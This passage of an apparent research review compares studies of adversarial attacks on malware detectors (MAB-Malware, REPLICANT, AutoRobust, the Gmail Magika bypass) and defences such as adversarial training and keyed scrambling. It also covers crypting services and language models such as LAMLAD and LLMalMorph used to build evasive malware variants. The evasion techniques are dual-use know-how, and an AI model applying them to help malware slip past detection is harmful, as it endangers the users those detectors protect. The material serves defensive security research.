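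That computation may not be much of an obstacle on Windows. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček et al., 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the fastest of five tools averaged 5.73 seconds per sample. At that speed, one machine could process 10,000 files in 16 hours. Android attacks are slower. At three minutes per app, 10,000 apps would take about three weeks. Reusing a chain therefore saves an Android attacker a lot of time but might make little difference to a Windows attacker.

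### Queries before and after hardening

Jurečková and colleagues measured how many queries a tailored attack needed before and after hardening. For each of three families of Windows malware, they trained a random forest on EMBER's features, using a dataset of 250 malicious and 250 harmless files. The attack, MAB-Malware, tries transformations on a file until the file evades detection or the attack reaches a limit, then removes any transformations that weren't needed.

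They compared an undefended detector with detectors hardened by two kinds of adversarial training. The simpler kind was a single round of retraining on files that evaded the undefended detector. In the other, they repeatedly attacked the retrained detector, added the new evasive files to the earlier ones, and retrained it, until the attack found nothing new. They call this bilevel optimization because the attacker's search is nested inside the defender's, as in the min-max problem.

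| Family | Training | Evasion rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | Undefended | 95.83% | 15.93 |
| Mokes | One round | 6.25% | 932.33 |
| Mokes | Repeated rounds | 0% | none succeeded |
| Strab | Undefended | 77.36% | 31.17 |
| Strab | One round | 45.28% | 79.71 |
| Strab | Repeated rounds | 1.89% | 3,118 |
| DCRat | Undefended | 96.00% | 16.44 |
| DCRat | One round | 90.00% | 60.13 |
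| DCRat | Repeated rounds | 0% | none succeeded |

The hundredfold increase for Strab, from about 31 queries to 3,118, seems to be based on a single evasive file. The evasion rates are consistent with test sets of 48 malicious files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat, and Strab's rate of 1.89% would be one file out of 53. By the same reasoning, the average of 932 queries for Mokes comes from three files.

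The average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the queries an attacker spends on files that never evade detection. Suppose the attacker gives up on a file after 4,000 queries. Against the undefended Strab detector, there were 12 failures and 41 successes, so the attacker would need about 1,200 queries per evasive file. After repeated training, there were 52 failures and one success, and the attacker would need about 211,000. On this assumption, that number rose about 176-fold, so the reported average understates the increase. When the defence stops every attack, as it did for Mokes and DCRat, there is no average to report.

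A higher query count doesn't guarantee much protection. One round of training nearly quadrupled the average query count for DCRat, but 60 queries is still a small number for an automated tool, and 90% of the files still evaded detection. The attack stopped working abruptly, but only after three rounds of training, each of which added 155 evasive files to the training data.

Repeated training did not reduce accuracy on unmodified files for any family, and for Strab accuracy rose from 90% to 98%. But the task was unusually easy because each detector had to recognise only one family. Jurečková and colleagues chose families on which MAB-Malware had worked well, and used that tool for both training and testing. An attacker with another tool might need far fewer queries.

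### Harder attacks that still succeed

Chen and colleagues showed with PDF files that hardening can make evasion take much more work without preventing it. A PDF is a tree of objects, and their detector, a neural network, records which paths exist in that tree. They trained it by calculating an upper limit on the loss over all permitted changes to a file and then reducing that limit. The permitted changes were inserting anything into one of the tree's main branches or deleting from one.

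This guarantees, for 99.68% of the malicious test files, that no deletion within one branch can evade the detector. For 91.86%, it guarantees the same for insertions within one branch. Chen and colleagues then ran an attack without these limits, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly makes random changes to a population of files and keeps the most promising variants. The attack ran each variant in a sandbox to check that it was still malicious.

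The attack eventually got all 495 malicious files past both the undefended detector and the hardened one, but it used very different numbers of mutations (insertions, deletions or replacements of objects or branches) against each.

| | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Files eventually hidden | 100% | 100% |
| Mutations needed to hide every file | 2 | 43 |
| Median mutations per file | 1 | 11 |
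| Features changed to hide every file | up to 133 | up to 475 |
| Accuracy on unmodified files | 99.95% | 99.74% |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.56% |

Chen and colleagues report a 21-fold increase in mutations when comparing the hardest file for each detector. For a typical file, the increase was 11-fold. The number of changed features rose 3.6-fold. Measuring the evasion rate with no limit on the attacker's effort would have shown no benefit from hardening. Hardening also raised false alarms eightfold, though from a very low level.

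The attack took between three days and two weeks for each detector it fully evaded, an average of roughly 9 to 41 minutes for each of the 495 files, including the sandbox runs. That would be slow for a service handling thousands of files, but it would hardly deter an attacker with one important target.

When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to the hardened detector by spreading its changes over more branches, the median number of mutations fell from 11 to 8, while the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289. By mutation count the attack took less effort, but a defender who tracked only feature changes would have thought it took more and mistaken an improved attack for a weaker one.

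Chen and colleagues also tested monotone detectors. Insertions cannot evade these, but the attacker could move the malicious code to another part of the file, which removes some features and adds others. A single move hid about 70% of the files from one such detector. They report that evading their own detectors took up to ten times as many feature changes and 3.7 times as many mutations as evading the monotone one. A version they also trained against insertions throughout the tree still caught 44% of the files after a three-week attack, but its false positive rate was 1.89%.

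### Putting different prices on features

Counting changed features treats them all as equally easy to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that the difficulty varies between features and also with the direction of the change. It is easier to add a redundant library to a program than to remove one that it needs, and easier to remove a digital signature than to add one from Microsoft. They therefore give each feature $j$ two weights, $w_j^+$ for increasing it and $w_j^-$ for decreasing it, and define the cost of an attack as

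$$\text{cost} = \sum_{j:\,x'_j > x_j} w_j^+ (x'_j - x_j) + \sum_{j:\,x'_j < x_j} w_j^- (x_j - x'_j)$$

where $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the values of the feature before and after the attack. Suppose that adding one library costs 1 unit and removing one costs 4. Adding three libraries then costs 3 units, less than removing a single one, although it is the larger change.

The training method uses similar information when it builds decision trees. For each candidate threshold, it finds the training samples that an attacker with a limited budget could push across, and assigns them to whichever side makes the split worse. It then picks the threshold that works best under these pessimistic assumptions. The method is therefore less likely to split on features that are easy to change, because an attacker can move many samples across any threshold on them.

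The researchers tested the method on malicious links in Twitter posts, so the results may not carry over to malware. They attacked the detectors with a solver that finds the lowest-cost evasion in feature space, so a weak search could not make a detector look strong. The best detector raised the average cost of evasion from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6, but its accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54% and its false positive rate rose from 0.89% to 4.09%.

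The size of the increase depended on how the researchers measured cost. For the same detector, three other sets of weights gave increases of about seven to nine times, and simply adding up the changes to all features gave an increase of about six times.

Training against an attacker with a larger budget did not always help. In the series that included the best detector, training with the largest budget more than doubled the false positive rate, to 9.62%, and the cost of evasion fell to 0.034, about a third of the best result.

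Chen and colleagues suggest that weights could be in dollars, but the weights in their experiments reflect only their own judgement of each feature's relative difficulty. None of these studies measures an attacker's costs in money. A hundredfold increase in queries might add only a few cents per file if the attacker can run the detector privately, while a much smaller increase could end an attack that relies on accounts the vendor can suspend.

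## How attackers adapt to a hardened detector

Labaca-Castro and colleagues claim that hardening shifts the cost of finding new universal perturbations back to the attacker. The size of that cost depends on the attacker's cheapest alternative. If the possible responses cost $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ per evasive sample, hardening raises the attacker's cost only to

$$C_{\text{after}} = \min(C_1, C_2, \ldots)$$

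In the hypothetical example with 10,000 samples, hardening raised the attacker's cost from 1.11 units to at least 3.12. If the attacker could instead get files past another part of the detection system for 2 units each, hardening would have less than doubled the cost.

An attacker can search again with the same transformations, find new ones, tailor the changes to each sample, prepare the attack on a substitute detector, or avoid the hardened model. Labaca-Castro and colleagues tested only the first of these against malware detectors hardened on universal perturbations. Other studies tested the rest on detectors hardened differently or not at all, so their evidence is indirect. Mummadi and colleagues' experiments with images suggest that hardening on universal perturbations protects less well against tailored attacks.

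### Repeated attack and retraining

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, hardened a neural network that is one component of a well-known commercial antivirus product. The network classifies programs by their behaviour. A sandbox runs each program for 150 seconds and records the files, registry keys, system functions and other resources the program uses, and the network takes a summary of that record as input. The researchers trained it on 26,200 Windows programs, and the malware among them came from three families.

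AutoRobust uses a reinforcement-learning agent as the attacker. The agent can add entries to a program's report and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't remove any, since removal would usually mean rewriting the source code. In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacked the network, and the researchers then retrained the network on both the original and modified reports, with correct labels. After the last round, they trained a new agent from scratch and tested it on held-out programs.

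The table compares AutoRobust with ordinary training and gradient-based adversarial training. The average report had about 1,000 entries, so the limits on changes were generous.

| Task | Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unmodified programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
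| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe this as a fall in attack success from about 100% to about 0%. The 100% comes from the network that sorts malware into families, where an attack succeeds if the malware is assigned to the wrong family. For the network that separates malware from harmless programs, which is the one that matters for evasion, success fell from 74–80% to 0–1.6%. That is still a very large improvement, and it did not reduce accuracy.

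They also offer a formal measure of robustness. Suppose the attacker's reward $R$ is 1 for each program that evades detection and 0 for each that does not. The average reward of the best possible strategy, $\pi^*$, is then the share of programs that an ideal attacker could hide, and the detector is robust with probability

$$p = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$$

An agent that hides 1.6% of programs would give $p = 0.984$ only if no better strategy exists. Training an agent can't rule one out, so 0.984 is an upper limit on the detector's robustness to these changes.

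Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also limit the changes an attacker can make. They list malware authors among the adversaries but exclude changes to source code. This exclusion fits a service that receives finished files from its customers, but it fits a malware author much less well, because an author can rewrite the program.

To save time, the researchers edited the sandbox reports instead of the programs. They checked by hand on a few programs that such changes could be made without breaking the malware. A full training session took 45 hours on average, while running every modified program in the sandbox would have taken an estimated seven years. The agent chose different changes for each report, so the experiment shows resistance to tailored attacks that use known tools but did not test a universal perturbation.

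### Reusing a policy instead of a modification

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that reuses a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next change to a sample based on its current features. The attacker trains the policy only once, then uses it to tailor the changes to each sample.

REPLICANT trains an agent on a substitute Android detector. At each step, the agent either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the modified malware to the detector. It earns 100 points for evading detection and loses one point for each addition and each failed submission, so it learns to use few of both. Each agent trained on 25,000 simulated attempts, all against the substitute, so the owner of the target detector would have seen none of them.

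The agent then attacked a target that returned only a verdict, using at most 20 queries per app. McFadden and colleagues used apps from 2021 to 2024, seven kinds of classifier and three feature sets, which gave 1,764 combinations of substitute and target. None of these targets was hardened by the method the researchers tested later. The table compares the agent's policy with the older transfer attack, in which the attacker modifies an app until it evades the substitute and then submits the finished app to the target.

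| Difference between substitute and target | Policy: evasion rate | Policy: queries per app | Finished apps: evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of classifier | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Classifier, features and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| All combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The comparison favours the policy, which gets up to 20 attempts per app, while a finished app gets one. The policy overtook the finished apps within about three queries on average. An attacker who can't risk even one or two detections might still do better with finished apps.

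Averaged over all combinations, the policy used about nine queries for each app that evaded detection ($7.4/0.788$). A universal perturbation needs no queries once it has been found, so it still takes less work to apply as long as it works. The policy is more useful when one fixed set of changes no longer hides enough samples.

Much of REPLICANT's success came from its toolkit. An agent that picked additions and submissions at random evaded detection 59.4% of the time, and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, adapted to the same conditions, did so 65.2% of the time. With learning, REPLICANT reached 78.8%, 13.6 percentage points more than the Pierazzi attack.

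### Hardening against learned policies

McFadden and colleagues also used the attack to train detectors, in 15 rounds like those of AutoRobust. In each round they trained a new agent with full access to the current detector, collected every evasive app the agent produced while learning, and added these apps to the detector's training data. They hardened a second set of detectors with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. They then ran both attacks from scratch, again with full access, on detectors that used DREBIN's features.

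| Attack used in training | Success of a new learned policy | Success of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the learned policy protected better against both attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the many different combinations an agent tries while it is still learning. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues keeps producing similar apps because it always takes the addition that looks best at that moment.

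Results varied widely around these averages from one classifier to another. The random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, was the most resistant after policy training, and the two attacks succeeded against it only 1.9% and 3.7% of the time. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack still evaded one neural network, HCC, 51.2% of the time.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues' linear detector stayed vulnerable to long chains after hardening, but a new policy evaded McFadden and colleagues' linear detector only 9.8% of the time after policy training. When McFadden and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, a new policy evaded it 99.9% of the time. The greedy search used in training may therefore contribute to the poor results for linear detectors, along with the limits of a linear model. Policy training also lowered the linear detector's F1 score in the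 first month of testing from 81.7% to 73.7%, and the average across all seven classifiers fell from 80.4% to 74.8%.

For a plain neural network with two hidden layers, the choice of training attack mattered much less. A new attack policy succeeded 7.2% of the time against the network trained on policy attacks, and 12.1% of the time against the one trained on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. This is somewhat reassuring about the network that Labaca-Castro and colleagues hardened with a greedy search, although their search produced less varied samples because it looked for only one chain per minibatch.

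### New transformations

To test whether hardening protects against new tools, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. They then gave the attacker the other half in stages, training a new attack policy at each stage. The attacker evaded detection 8.7% of the time with only the pieces used in hardening, and 91.3% of the time with the full collection. Against detectors hardened on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

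Half of the 3,143 pieces in the full collection for DREBIN's features is about 1,570, slightly more than the 1,395 that Labaca-Castro and colleagues used. A toolkit of that size is evidently not broad enough to protect against pieces left out of it. But the attacker in this test had full access to the detector and could tailor the additions to each app. One fixed chain of new pieces might succeed less often, though neither group tested this.

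How much this helps attackers depends on what new pieces cost. The experiment did not measure that cost, because McFadden and colleagues took their pieces from earlier studies. On Android, new pieces may be cheap because they come from ordinary harmless apps, which are plentiful, and software can extract them automatically. In the cost model, a cheap toolkit is worth buying even for small operators. On Windows, new transformations may cost considerably more.

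The defender can collect code from harmless apps too. When both sides had the full collection, a new attack policy succeeded only 9.9% of the time, so a defender who collects more code than attackers do could stay ahead for a while. The defender has to retrain whenever attackers find code outside the collection, and Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro proposed incremental patches for this situation.

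An attacker may not need new tools if the old ones can make larger changes. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, detectors hardened on feature-space changes of one size resisted changes up to that size but not larger ones. Lucas and colleagues' networks, however, resisted much longer attacks than those used in training, so not every hardened detector has this weakness.

### Old attacks against updated detectors

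Attackers who keep using their old policies against a hardened detector rarely succeed. McFadden and colleagues tested policies trained on the original detectors against hardened ones, over periods of up to three years. The success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.1% for policies learned with full access, and from 93.9% to 0.4% for those learned on a substitute. Hardening therefore forces the attacker to at least train a new policy. However, the substitute had not been hardened, and an attacker who suspects that the target has been could harden the substitute in the same way before training on it.

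A defender who hardens a detector once and then updates it normally could also lose much of the protection, even if attackers never improve. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, the success rate of the old policies climbed back to about 20%. The updates included new malware but no modified samples. Adding fresh evasive apps to each update kept the success rate below 1%, with an average F1 score of 49.0%, compared with 49.8% for updates without any hardening.

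### Avoiding the hardened detector

An attacker doesn't have to evade a hardened detector if the file never reaches it. Gmail first runs a fast scan of attachments for signatures of known malware, then uses a classifier to identify the file type, and finally examines the file with a scanner specialised in that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied the classifier, a neural network called Magika that Google had released as open source.

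Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in each of seven common formats, without breaking the format. The researchers had full access to the model because Gmail used the same parameters as the public version. With the Gmail team's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. The PDF had to get past other checks as well as Magika. One delivered file shows that the attack was possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed against the whole system.

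A simple calculation shows why this matters for hardening. Suppose that 90% of disguised files go to the wrong scanner and all of those get through, while the right scanner, after hardening, misses 20% of the disguised files it examines. The share that evades the whole system is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 92\%$$

Hardening the scanner so that it misses 20% of files instead of nearly 100% would have reduced total evasion by only about 8 percentage points. If the defender had also cut misrouting to 20%, total evasion would have fallen to 36%. These figures assume that misrouting and evading the scanner are independent, and that no other component catches the file.

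Nasr and colleagues considered adversarial training for Magika and rejected it. Training on changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. At Gmail's scale, even a small loss of accuracy affects many users. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

Google instead deployed a private version of the model that partly scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before classifying them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten, because more rounds would hide the patterns the classifier needs. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. In tests, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

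The fix makes attacks prepared on a substitute model much less effective, but does little against an attacker who obtains the key or can send the system a very large number of test files. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to keep Magika from being the weakest part of the system. They acknowledge that the number of bytes changed imperfectly measures an attacker's effort, since a motivated attacker can often change more.

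### Evasion services

Labaca-Castro and colleagues assumed an adversary that disguises malware for paying customers, and law enforcement has shut down such services. On 27 May 2025, the US Justice Department, working with Dutch and Finnish authorities, seized four domains and a server (The Hacker News, 2025). One domain belonged to AVCheck, which criminals used to check whether antivirus tools would detect their malware (CyberScoop, 2025). The others belonged to services for crypting, which the Justice Department defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. According to The Record, Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its type and crypting an essential step in deploying malware.

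A black-box attacker needs a way to modify a file and a verdict on the result, and the two kinds of service together provide both. REPLICANT's policy requires only such verdicts from its target. Closing a checking service therefore makes tailored attacks harder, whether or not the defender has hardened the detector, but it affects universal perturbations less.

The Justice Department's definition of crypting covers any method, so the seizures are not evidence that these services used machine learning or searched for universal perturbations. The services may still have relied on reuse. A tool that wraps every customer's malware in much the same way spreads its development cost over many files, as a universal perturbation does, and training a detector on files wrapped that way could make the tool less useful. The seizures also don't show how much evasion costs, so they can't supply the money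 values missing from the cost model.

### Whether criminals use machine-learning attacks

Nasr and colleagues say there are very few known cases in which real attackers used gradient-based attacks to harm a production system. They cite earlier research for the usual explanation, that such attacks are rarely the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal. In a blog post, the security company Rapid7 (2024) makes the same argument about universal perturbations, saying they take too much time and expertise, break too easily, and offer a worse return than writing new variants of existing malware. Rapid7 presents no data on what either option costs.

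Perturbations may be less difficult to make than has been argued. The Cylance bypass took about a week, and a single inserted piece of code hid nearly all the Android malware in Labaca-Castro and colleagues' test. Attackers can also find reusable modifications by trial and error, without computing a gradient, so a lack of gradient-based attacks does not mean that universal perturbations are rare.

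The argument that new malware is easier has better support. McFadden and colleagues measured how much malware their detectors missed when it hadn't been modified to evade them. Averaged over seven classifiers and three feature sets, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, 63.8% of malware from 2022 and 95.0% of malware from 2024. These rates include borderline apps that only two antivirus engines had flagged. When the researchers counted an app as malware only if at least four engines had flagged it, the detectors still missed 46.9% of the malware from 2022.

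An attacker can often get past an out-of-date detector with recent malware, without using a perturbation. Monthly updates raised the average F1 score over the test period from 26.7% to 49.8%, which still leaves many errors. Hardening such a detector on universal perturbations would make one kind of attack harder while leaving an easier one open. Hardening makes more sense for a detector that already recognises most new malware.

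### Language models and the attacker's search

REPLICANT chooses transformations automatically but needs an existing toolkit. Language models might automate part of building that toolkit, or make it easier to rewrite each program separately.

*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) presents LAMLAD, an attack that uses language models to choose changes to an app's features. The models fill two roles, a manipulator and an analyzer, and the researchers tried four pairings. As a defence, they added 50 evasive samples from each pairing to the training data and retrained the detectors. These 200 samples reduced the attack's success rate against a neural network by 32.86% on average. A defender can gain some protection from a small number of examples, at least against the attack that produced them. Because LAMLAD works on features, its success rate does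 not measure how easily an attacker could produce working apps.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) uses language models to generate variants of ten real malicious Windows programs from their source code. The programs range from 230 to about 8,000 lines and include several kinds of ransomware. The study compares the variants with those from an existing generator of adversarial malware and checks whether they still behave like the originals. It also measures the human work they require, which query counts and computing times don't include.

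Both studies date from 2025, and newer language models may need less help. Neither study looks for one modification that works across many samples, so they don't show whether language models reduce the cost of building a new universal toolkit. They are more relevant to the cost of tailoring changes to each sample. AutoRobust wasn't trained to resist source code rewrites, and a malware author who can automate them gains little from reusing a fixed modification. A service that receives only finished files can't use this method directly. If language models make tailored variants inexpensive for malware authors, hardening against universal perturbations would raise costs more for these services than for the authors who send them files.
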